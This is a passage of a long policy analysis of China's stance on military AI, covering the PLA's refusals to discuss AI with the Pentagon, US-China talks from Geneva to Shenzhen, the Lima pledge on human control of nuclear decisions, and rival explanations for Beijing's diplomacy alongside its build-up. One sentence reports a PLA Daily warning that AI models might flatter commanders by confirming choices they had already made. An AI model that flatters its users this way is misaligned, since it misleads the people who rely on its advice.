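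Buyers can also add autonomy to drones after purchase. Hosford found a small Chinese company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertising a module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits on a small quadcopter. An army could buy ordinary drones and the modules separately, and export records for the drones would show nothing unusual.

This makes autonomy much harder to verify than the number of missile silos, which satellites can count. Inspectors would have to read the weapon's code, confirm that every other weapon of the same type ran the same code and make sure that nobody changed it after they left. No major military is likely to allow that, since an enemy could also use the code to learn how to fool the weapon. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank told Allen in 2018 that he supported something like arms control for military robots but thought it would be uniquely difficult, because AI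 is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily".

Combat would provide better evidence, though not proof. If a drone kept turning towards a moving vehicle after jamming had cut its link to the operator, its software was probably guiding it, but the operator might have chosen the vehicle before the link failed. Wreckage could contain a chip powerful enough to recognize targets, but drones also use such chips to navigate. The most reliable evidence would be the weapon's logs or the testimony of the people who launched it, and the PLA would control both.

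Companies have reason to exaggerate how autonomous their weapons are. The PLA might also exaggerate autonomy to frighten an opponent, or hide it to keep its abilities secret. Kania warned about deliberate misdirection and thought the PLA's real abilities very likely went well beyond what public sources show. In 2020 she found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met the definition of an AI weapon in its own dictionary. Tests since then have been much more ambitious, but outsiders still can't tell from a video whether a person fired the weapon.

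## Has China's military been willing to discuss AI risks?

China's diplomats have held talks on AI with American officials, and Xi Jinping has discussed it with two American presidents. The PLA has been much less willing to discuss it. Its officers regularly meet their American counterparts to discuss ships, aircraft and crisis hotlines, but public accounts of those meetings do not seem to mention AI, and the PLA has refused at least twice to put AI on the agenda.

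### Two refusals

In a 2022 CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen revealed that the US Defense Department had twice asked the PLA to discuss ways to reduce the risks of military AI, and that both times the PLA had kept the subject off the agenda. The department made both requests while Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then responsible for bringing AI into the American forces. The requests were not classified, but the US government had never publicly acknowledged them.

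Allen worried mainly about accidents. In his example, a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI wrongly reports an American surprise attack, and China starts a war by "retaliating". In March 2021 a US national commission on AI had recommended that the two militaries discuss how AI affects stability in a crisis.

Allen's account is one-sided, and he gives neither the dates of the requests nor the PLA's reasons. But if the PLA kept AI off an agenda, the two sides were presumably planning to discuss something else. The PLA therefore seems to have objected to discussing AI in particular rather than to meeting Americans.

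Some prominent Chinese figures have called for agreements on military AI. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that as China's military caught up, China and the United States would almost certainly need more rules, including on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who was then a senior legislator, published similar calls. Both have worked with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Their articles show that people close to the government could safely argue for such agreements, at least to foreign readers, but they don't show that the PLA's leaders agreed.

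CISS has also held unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. Scholars and former officials attend such talks in a personal capacity, so they can try out ideas that their governments are not ready to propose, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* raises issues the two militaries could discuss. It divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases and warns that if governments retaliate with AI-enabled weapons, those weapons may fail too and make the crisis worse. It argues that governments first need a way to decide which triggers and responses matter most. Officers could discuss this without describing any weapons. Some PLA scholars have been willing to talk informally, as one did with Allen in 2018.

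### Geneva, May 2024

China suspended several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to resume military contacts and to start government talks on AI.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet, but China did not list anyone from the PLA. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology.

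The two governments did not agree on a second round of talks. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a veteran American diplomat writes that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated disputes. The Geneva meeting seems to fit that pattern, though it showed that the two governments could hold official talks on AI.

### A promise about nuclear weapons

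On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. It is still the clearest joint statement on military AI that China has made with the United States. Unlike Yang Tao, Xi could also speak for the PLA.

The promise required very little of either country, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. Since 2022 American policy had required a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers the information the president receives. Xi had no reason to give up the decision, since the Party insists on absolute control of the army and the Chinese analysts in Yuan's brief distrust AI in nuclear command.

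Even so, the statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler. Beijing may have held back an easy promise to get something in return, or feared that it would lead to more demanding ones. Either motive would suggest that China was reluctant to make even this commitment on military AI.

The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not what leads up to it. Suppose early-warning software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a thousand, an alarm is about 99% likely to be real. But the software may make more mistakes in a crisis, when an opponent is moving its forces in unfamiliar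 ways. If it then raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred, the chance that an alarm is real falls back to about 9%.

These figures are only illustrative, but a leader with a few minutes to respond would need to know which applied, and perhaps nobody could tell him. He could order a launch because of a false alarm without either country breaking the promise they made in Lima.

The statement also leaves out decision-support systems, which could recommend three options to the leader and omit the option of waiting. It does not cover conventional weapons either. If an uncrewed submarine without nuclear weapons followed a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, the government that owned the missiles might fear it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

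Stokes and Remler wanted experts to work out what human control over nuclear weapons would mean in practice. The two governments do not appear to have done this, and in 2025 China did not support Mexico's UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

A few days after the Lima meeting, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. It was the first time in a year that military talks had broken down, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which had also led it to suspend arms control talks between the two countries' diplomats in July.

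### The case for a military agenda

In October 2025 Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea. According to Stokes and Remler, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and held no talks on it in the following months. The United States shares responsibility for the lack of talks.

In May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing, Stokes and Remler called for the US and Chinese militaries to discuss AI in conventional weapons, in addition to holding talks on nuclear operations. They asked, for example, what should happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with the other's. If each side understood the other's systems better, it would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

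They thought progress would be easiest on military AI, because China and the United States both want to avoid an unintended war, whereas their companies compete in civilian AI. They conceded that Beijing had a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, such as the 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but thought that if China withdrew from talks or used them for propaganda, the United States would at least look responsible.

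Other Americans wanted talks without binding agreements. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supported crisis channels and seeking consensus on military AI, but warned against enforceable limits that would let other countries catch up. Allen complained that the PLA would not talk, but a PLA officer could fairly ask what the Americans would agree to.

At the Beijing summit that May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue. They also set up new bodies to manage the relationship, but CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* suggests that these bodies left out AI, military technology and other difficult subjects.

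### September 2026

The AI dialogue began between trade officials. In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Military officers do not usually attend such consultations, so the PLA probably took no part.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold another round of dialogue by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump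 administration's preferred term.

According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to sign it "as soon as possible". But neither report links the memorandum to AI, and the announcements about the AI channel do not mention the militaries.

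This separation could cause trouble in an emergency. If a Chinese uncrewed vessel rammed an American warship at night because its software had misread the warship's course, an official on the AI channel might understand the software but not know what the vessel was doing there. An officer on the Defense Telephone Link, an existing line between the two militaries, might know what the vessel was doing but not understand its software. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* found the existing lines inadequate in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The new channel could fix this, but only if the officers responsible for the vessel can use it.

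In mid-November the governments had still not made clear who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what each side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next round of talks to cover human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary did not list that subject. The round was due that month, but neither government had announced a separate date for it.

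### The officers' own meetings

PLA officers did meet American officials twice in November. On 2 and 3 November, Senior Colonel Wang Wei, from the PLA office that handles foreign military contacts, attended the annual crisis communication talks in Washington, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither the American summary nor the Chinese account in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) mentions AI.

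The South China Morning Post, as relayed by the Russian magazine Profile, attributed the slow progress on the military memorandum to divisions within the American administration. If that is correct, the PLA was not the main obstacle this time.

Chinese and US military officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for their regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reported that they reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters and agreed on the agenda for a 2027 working group. The article does not mention AI or uncrewed craft, and does not list the 2027 agenda items.

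In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren consider the maritime talks a useful model for AI. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both get something practical from it. The maritime talks also show that PLA officers can discuss accidents with a rival in some detail. But China suspended the talks in 2022, so even a regular dialogue may stop when relations are worst and the countries need it most.

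| Date | Meeting or request | Who took part for China | Did they discuss AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | Two American requests for military talks on AI | PLA | No, the PLA refused |
| May 2024 | AI talks in Geneva | Diplomats and other civilian officials | Yes |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Xi | Yes, including nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi in South Korea | Xi | Briefly |
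| September 2026 | AI talks alongside trade consultations | PLA role not reported | Yes |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Xi | Yes |
| 2–3 November 2026 | Crisis communication talks | PLA | Not mentioned |
| 18–20 November 2026 | Maritime safety talks | PLA | Not mentioned |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Xi | Yes; the military pledge appears only in the American account |

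### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

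China's account has no such pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His remark covers all AI and does not mention the military. Xinhua attributed it to Xi, whereas elsewhere in the article it reported that "the two sides agreed" to draw up a plan for their relationship.

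The American version is more specific, but Bessent worded it in several ways with different meanings. A rule about "any military decisions" could require a person to approve each target. A rule about "major military actions" would let a single drone choose and attack a tank. Bessent also said in the interview that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. A general could satisfy that by ordering an air campaign and letting software choose all the targets.

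China's wording is broader but no stricter, because Xi did not say what "control" requires, nor did the Foreign Ministry in 2021. Neither version clearly forbids a drone swarm that an officer has launched but can no longer stop.

Voice of America reported that the military pledge appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent may have described a real oral agreement, since American diplomats at the weapons talks in Geneva also said that week that the leaders had discussed autonomous weapons. Or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into a firmer commitment, since he was presenting the pledge as one of the trip's major achievements. Both governments published the nuclear promise after Lima, so China can put such an agreement in writing when it wants to.

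*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the pledge would work by 28 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Reasons to refuse, and the charge of easy credit

China often presents its refusals to hold military talks as a response to American behaviour. Its main complaint is about arms sales to Taiwan, which it considers part of its territory, but it also objects to sanctions. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then defence minister, declined to meet Austin while under American sanctions imposed in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. The sanctions did not legally prevent a meeting, but it was reasonable for China to object to talks on such unequal terms.

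China also has a strategic reason to be wary of talks that make military encounters safer. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast much more often than Chinese ones patrol near America's. If better rules made these patrols less dangerous, the United States might run more of them. Washington tends to think both sides need crisis talks most when relations are bad, while Beijing tends to treat the talks as a benefit it can withdraw.

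These complaints explain cancelled meetings better than they explain the refusals Allen described. If the PLA was willing to meet but not to discuss AI, arms sales and sanctions don't explain much, because they would be reasons to object to the whole meeting.

A desire for secrecy fits the refusals better. An army that is behind can lose more by describing its systems, because a stronger opponent could learn their weaknesses and exploit them. PLA writers have complained about poor testing standards and scarce combat data, and their commanders would not want to confirm such problems to the Pentagon. The United States publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, but it risks less by doing so. China's reason for secrecy should weaken as it catches up, which is close to what Zhou predicted in 2020.

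Secrecy also does not justify refusing all discussion of AI. Allen wanted to know about the PLA's testing and safety procedures, which the PLA might well want to keep secret. But officers could agree on how to report a malfunction without explaining what caused it.

Chinese commentators also suspect American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, many of them said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway. Washington did tighten them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department took new steps to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent defended such restrictions and praised the agreement on military AI in the same interview.

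Allen argues that China gets credit for proposing dialogue without taking part in it. He pointed to Global Times, a Party newspaper, which had praised China's "global responsibility" for proposing rules on military AI, and to an Oxford researcher who had described China's diplomacy as encouraging. Neither mentioned the PLA's refusals, which were not public at the time.

The charge was strong in 2022 and is somewhat weaker now, because Xi has since made a joint promise about nuclear weapons and agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. But the nuclear promise required him to give up almost nothing, and the officers who would use the weapons have not publicly taken part in the dialogue. China has also gained from the talks by appearing cooperative, and so has the Trump administration, which advertised a pledge that neither government had put in writing.

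The PLA could answer the charge without revealing many secrets. Each year, American and Chinese officers review their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. They could add rules on what a crew should do when it meets an uncrewed vessel that does not respond, and whom the crew should call if the vessel hits something.

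## Why do the diplomacy and the build-up run side by side?

China has asked for limits on autonomous weapons since 2016, while the PLA has tried to get as much military AI as it can. Researchers and officials explain this in at least five ways. China may want a good reputation and a way to slow its rivals. Its diplomats and officers may pursue separate aims with little coordination. China may be willing to accept limits if the United States does, and may be arming itself in the meantime. It may see no contradiction, because it has promised only to control military AI. Or the Party's leaders may themselves want human control, because they could not command a weapon that acts alone.

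Several of these explanations could be true at once, and much of the evidence does little to distinguish between them. An observation is useful here only if one explanation makes it much more likely than another does. To take invented figures, suppose a government that wanted diplomatic credit without giving much up would be 90% likely to define autonomous weapons as narrowly as China has, and a government that saw no conflict between its diplomacy and its build-up would be 80% likely to do so. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally probable would, after reading China's definition, put the first at only 53% and the second at 47%.

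### A good name, and slower rivals

Kania suggested in 2018 that China might be supporting a ban to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces must pay more attention to public opinion. This would fit the PLA's concept of "legal warfare", which means using the law to restrict an opponent and make its conduct look illegitimate. Kania saw a precedent in cyberspace, where Beijing repeatedly denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while the PLA developed its own offensive capabilities.

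Allen's CSIS commentary suggests, more simply, that China had little to gain from joining talks, because it already had the credit for proposing them and could read a good deal about American safety measures anyway.

If reputation were the main motive, China would make broad appeals, criticize the United States and support any popular text that required nothing of it, while the PLA bought whatever it wanted. Chinese officials' speeches fit this pattern well. Xinhua reported that in March 2026, after reports that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran, Jiang Bin objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) calls Beijing's criticism hypocritical because the PLA will almost certainly use AI in battle too. In October, Sun Xiaobo blamed American conduct for the stalemate in arms control, according to Xinhua's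 *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

Concern for its reputation explains China's votes much less well. China abstained on the mild 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. It abstained again in 2025, according to Mako's Lieber Institute article, so the UN library was probably wrong to list it as a sponsor. In February 2026 it could have signed the REAIM declaration in A Coruña just as the United States was refusing to, and looked like the more responsible power while giving up almost nothing. A government that cared mainly about its reputation would probably have supported at least one of these texts.

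The idea that China wants to slow its rivals has even less support. A government with that aim would propose a ban that covered American weapons but not its own. China's five-feature definition covers almost no country's weapons, so the Pentagon would lose nothing by accepting it.

China has also promoted international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology at the UN. In December 2026 the General Assembly again passed a Chinese resolution on the subject, and the Foreign Ministry said that building barriers in science and technology goes against what people want, CGTN reported. This looks like a response to American export controls. If other countries followed the resolution, it would do more to speed up China's technological development than to slow any country's.

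Kania did not think Chinese arms control was always for show. She cited research by the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that China has sometimes accepted treaties that constrained it.

### A ministry and an army with separate aims

Qiao-Franco and Bode offer a less cynical explanation. They trace China's position to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. People in each area develop their own sense of how much control a person needs over a machine, and these views pull the official position in different directions. The narrow definition might then be a compromise that let diplomats support a ban while engineers and officers kept the uses of AI they considered beneficial.

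Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Panda (2020), in *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*, that Chinese government bodies work in separate compartments. This creates "multiple veto players" and makes it hard to agree on what limits China could accept. Zhao also thought the bureaucracy lacked the expertise to make concrete proposals. He was talking about nuclear weapons, but military AI policy could have the same problem. If every department can block a text, they will agree only on wording that requires nothing of any of them. That could explain why China's papers on military AI are so general and why it has not revised its five features since 2022.

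If poor coordination were the main cause, the PLA would talk about AI differently from the diplomats, its tenders would ignore the diplomats' conditions, and its officers would stay away from diplomatic meetings. Some evidence fits this explanation. China listed nobody from the PLA at the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, and the PLA's dictionary defines an AI weapon much more broadly than the diplomats do.

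But the PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily, says much the same about human control as the diplomats do. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the paper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases about AI, command and Party control. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

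Most of this rise came from the newspaper writing more about AI in general. Its articles mentioning AI went from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share containing the assurance rose only from just under 5% to about 6%. Still, the assurance did not become less common as the PLA grew more enthusiastic about AI. The PLA Daily publishes nothing without official permission, so the Central Military Commission has in effect approved this message for years. Lim warns that the counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain phrases, not what officers privately believe.

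The PLA clearly knows the principle its diplomats promote. A narrower version of the explanation is still plausible, in which the diplomats and the military both accept human control but nobody turns it into instructions for the engineers. Even this version would be weak if many PLA tenders turned out to require human approval of attacks.

### Limits for both countries, or for neither

Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter who called military AI a prisoner's dilemma, comes close to arguing that China arms itself only because others do. The best evidence for this is how closely Chinese military writers watch the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese journal articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contain both "intelligent" and "military". Ninety mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined.

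The timing also fits. Chinese authors published very little on the subject until 2015. Interest grew quickly after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its lead through new technology, in late 2014, and after the 2016 victories of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. In 2017 China published a national AI plan that some analysts say closely resembled two White House documents from the year before.

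Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University argued in 2016 that military AI was urgent because an army that falls behind in it may never recover, as "war may not give you time to catch up". Hu contrasted this with mechanization, where an army can catch up by buying equipment, and networks, where it can catch up gradually. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* found that Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up.

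Chinese diplomats seem to share this fear. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an internet forum, quotes researchers who interviewed Chinese delegates to the UN expert group. The delegates did not consider China's definition narrow, because they thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries like the United States. If they were sincere, they wanted to ban weapons they feared, even if China's critics consider them unlikely.

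China's fear of the United States does not show that China would stop building military AI if the United States did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whether or not the other does, so an American promise to stop would make it more tempting for China to continue. If China would accept limits provided the United States did too, the two countries are in what game theorists call an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers joint restraint to being ahead and builds only because it doubts the other will hold back.

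| | Best outcome | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only we build | Both hold back | Both build | Only they build |
| Assurance game | Both hold back | Only we build | Both build | Only they build |

An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma both lead to an arms race when neither side trusts the other, so the race does not show which one China is playing. Trust would be enough to end the race in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a way to punish cheating. In the article Geopolitechs summarized, Jin added that any rules on military AI would be extremely hard to verify, which makes the race difficult to end in either case.

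The most useful evidence is how China responded when the United States accepted a limit first, though there are only a few such cases. Xi's agreement in Lima supports the explanation, because American policy already required a human in the loop for nuclear decisions when he agreed to something similar. But in 2023 China abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States voted for, and in 2024 it did not endorse the REAIM blueprint, which the United States endorsed.

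Missiles are a worse precedent. For about three decades, the INF Treaty banned the United States and Russia from having land-based medium- and intermediate-range missiles. China was not a party and built a large arsenal of them, so American restraint was not enough to make China hold back. Zhao told Panda that China considered these missiles critical in any conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea and strongly wanted to keep its advantage. The comparison is a little unfair, because the treaty was never meant to be a bargain with China and the United States has other ways to strike targets in Asia.

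Zhao also explained that equal limits might not appeal to Beijing because most Chinese strategists regard arms control as a tool that stronger countries use against weaker ones. If both sides froze their military AI today, whichever was behind would stay behind, which anyone who agrees with Hu would consider disastrous. China might therefore become more willing to accept limits once it has caught up. The 140 articles are mostly about catching up, but Yuan finds that Chinese analysts see AI as a chance to "overtake on a curve", as a racing driver passes a rival on a bend. If China's leaders agree, they may not want to stop at equality.

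In 2020, Zhao thought China was quite interested in discussing how new military technologies might cause a crisis. Within two years, Allen revealed that the PLA had twice refused to discuss AI. The interest Zhao noticed may have been real among scholars and diplomats. If so, it would support poor coordination as an explanation as much as it supports reciprocity.

### Nothing to reconcile

China says the two efforts are compatible. In February 2026 Li Chijiang told the REAIM summit that intelligentization was a major trend in armed forces worldwide, and that China would advance it without engaging in an AI arms race with other countries. This is a fairly ordinary position, since countries that have ratified the Geneva Conventions still buy artillery and are accused of hypocrisy only if they shell civilians.

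PLA writers also tend to treat autonomy and control as parts of the same project. Morris and colleagues found calls for both greater autonomy and human supervision in the PLA's commentary. Some writers warned of a "Tacitus Trap", in which an AI system makes so many errors, or is so opaque, that commanders stop believing it even when it is right. An army that wants its commanders to use AI therefore has its own reasons to keep it understandable and supervised.

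This explanation fits China's official texts better than the others do, because none of those texts commits China to giving up military AI. It also fits the votes reasonably well, since a government that wanted regulation but feared a broad ban might well abstain. The PLA's purchases are fully consistent with it too, but this is partly a weakness, because they cannot support the explanation if almost anything the PLA buys is compatible with controlled military AI.

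The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a weapon that the PLA had fielded and could not stop. The Atlas swarm comes closest, though there is no report that the PLA has it. The PLA's refusals to talk also cast some doubt on the explanation, because a military confident in its controls could describe them in general terms without revealing how its weapons work.

China's claim that it is not in a race is harder to defend than its claim to want control. In 2017 Wang Li, who worked for the same state group whose logo later appeared on the Atlas launcher, wrote that the leading military powers believed "the future arms race is an intelligent race". Wang concluded that China "urgently needs to catch up". Wang was not a government spokesman and blamed other countries for starting the race, but presumably thought China was in it.

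Few of the 140 Chinese articles cautioned against hurrying, but Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA.

### A weapon that obeys the Party

Metcalf (2022) argues in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* that the PLA's biggest ethical problem with AI is how to benefit from autonomous weapons while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. The PLA treats military ethics as a political subject and teaches that ethical behaviour follows from obeying the Party. At some point the operator of an autonomous weapon has to hand control to the software, which Metcalf says current PLA doctrine does not accept.

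Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) studied official, military and academic sources for *China and the Ethics of Military AI* and found three defining principles in the Chinese debate. One is human control led by the Party. Another is the use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security, which sounds more like the reputation explanation. The two motives can coexist, since a leader might insist on controlling his own weapons and still be vague about it abroad.

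As an example of the Party's problem with disobedient machines, Kania described a Chinese chatbot that went offline after someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party and it answered "No". A disobedient weapon could threaten the leadership itself rather than just embarrass it, so this explanation is plausible even if China's leaders care nothing for foreign opinion.

If Party control were the main motive, China's texts would stress obedience to command more than the protection of civilians. The 2025 white paper does this when it says human control is meant "to prevent unauthorized actions". The PLA would also want to buy secure radio links, ways to cancel an attack, and software that lets senior leaders follow operations in detail. It would have little reason to discuss any of this with foreigners.

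The main evidence against this explanation is that the PLA's own arguments are rarely about the Party. None of the writings on AI ethics that Metcalf examined discussed the Party. Lim found that when the PLA Daily defended human command, it used operational language more than twenty times as often as language about Party control. In a 2021 debate in the newspaper, a writer named Liang expected unmanned systems to eventually do nearly all the fighting. Another, Hong, replied that people must keep the "right to fire", and cited the laws of war and the civilians killed by American drones. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that the PLA Daily had raised another practical worry, warning that AI models might flatter commanders by confirming choices they had already made.

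Metcalf and Lim both hesitate to conclude that the Party is unimportant. Its control may be so obvious to PLA writers that they see no need to mention it. Officers may also argue for commanders' control because it protects their own jobs. But the Party is usually prominent in PLA writing on ethics, so its absence here is some evidence that these writers have other reasons for wanting human control.

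Party control could also lead to more autonomy. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that Lim discusses, three of the CSET researchers who studied the PLA's tenders suspect, as Nouwens does, that China's leaders may use AI to make up for officers they do not trust. Such leaders might accept a weapon that officers in the field could not control, as long as Beijing could.

Lim doubts that this would work, because much of the AI would depend on reports from the same officers. Suppose a brigade has 60 working drones, but its commander has seen his superiors disappear in the purges and reports 90. Planning software would then assign the brigade 50% more missions than it could fly, and the leader in Beijing would see a plan that looked precise. Systems that rely on radar or sonar would be affected much less. The Central Military Commission knows that officers lie, since it warned against "fabricated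 training results" in its disciplinary regulations of late 2025. But among roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control, Lim found none that connected the fear of purges with the quality of the data military AI would use.

Metcalf also expects the PLA to adopt fully autonomous weapons once it is satisfied that it can control them. If he is right, the Party's wish for control will restrain the PLA only while the technology is unreliable.

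### Explanations that fit the same facts

The table shows what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Main motive | Texts | Votes | Purchases | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and slower rivals | Broad appeals, criticism of the United States | Yes whenever it costs nothing | Whatever the PLA wants | Enthusiastic in public, evasive in private |
| Separate aims | Vague, with the PLA using different language | Cautious and slow to change | No sign of the diplomats' conditions | Diplomats attend, officers stay away |
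| Limits if the United States accepts them | Equal limits for major powers | Yes when Washington accepts the same limit | Follow American programmes | Willing if Washington offers something |
| No contradiction | Control, never abstention | Yes to regulation, no to broad bans | Large, with controls specified | Willing to describe its controls |
| Party control | Obedience to command | Little interest | Secure links and ways to cancel attacks | Little need for them |

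The same evidence often fits more than one explanation. The PLA's absence from AI talks is what we would expect if China wanted credit without giving anything up, if its ministries did not coordinate, or if its leaders considered control of its military AI an internal matter. An order from Xi for officers to attend would help to separate these explanations. If the officers then discussed procedures seriously, poor coordination would look like it had been the main obstacle. If they only complained about Taiwan, the desire for credit would look more likely.

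China's criticism of the United States is equally hard to interpret, because a government that feared American weapons would sound much like one that wanted to embarrass Washington. The United States would have to offer a real limit, such as a verifiable ban on weapons that find and attack people without human supervision, to learn which motive is behind the criticism. A government that feared those weapons would have a strong reason to accept. The United States has not made such an offer, so nobody outside China's leadership can be confident of the motive.

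A PLA that wants reliable AI and a Party that wants obedient AI would both keep people in command for now, so the two motives are also hard to distinguish. They might lead to different decisions if a drone were jammed during an attack. Officers who cared only about results would let it continue if its software was accurate enough, while leaders who cared most about control would want it to abandon the attack.

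### What the United States does too

American officials also promise restraint while building weapons. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, quotes an American statement that "now is the time to scale" autonomous systems while remaining "steadfast to our responsible and ethical approach". The statement is very similar to the sentence in which China's white paper rejects an arms race and promises to advance military AI.

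Some of the conflict between China's diplomacy and its build-up has little to do with its political system. Kania found in 2020 that no major military was willing to accept serious limits on development. Kania also saw no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than others to remove people from decisions. In 2026 Horowitz and Kahn described a growing gap between international talks, which focus on risks, and the speed at which armed forces everywhere are adopting AI. Any country building AI weapons also has a reason to prefer rules vague enough to allow them.

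Checking is difficult outside China too. A UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. But Bode et al. (2023) note that it is hard to verify whether the drones were in a fully autonomous mode, and the head of their manufacturer insists that an operator has to push a button.

China and the United States also spur each other's build-up. Kania thought that American announcements such as the Third Offset might have led China to redouble its efforts, and advised the Pentagon to be careful about what it revealed. China's swarms and parades presumably have a similar effect on American planners. *The US Factor* calls this a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it feels insecure and so makes the other feel less secure. The article also expresses hope that American influence can promote safety, since Chinese strategists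 copy American ideas about safety as well as weapons.

The clearest difference is that the Pentagon publishes its rules on autonomy and the PLA does not. PLA researchers who want to raise a concern often do so indirectly. Metcalf explains that they summarize Western scholars who share it, because only the Party may recommend policy. Scientists at the National University of Defense Technology, for example, cited only foreign publications in a study of the ethics of autonomous weapons. This makes it hard for foreign readers to tell whether a PLA author shares a concern or is only reviewing the literature.

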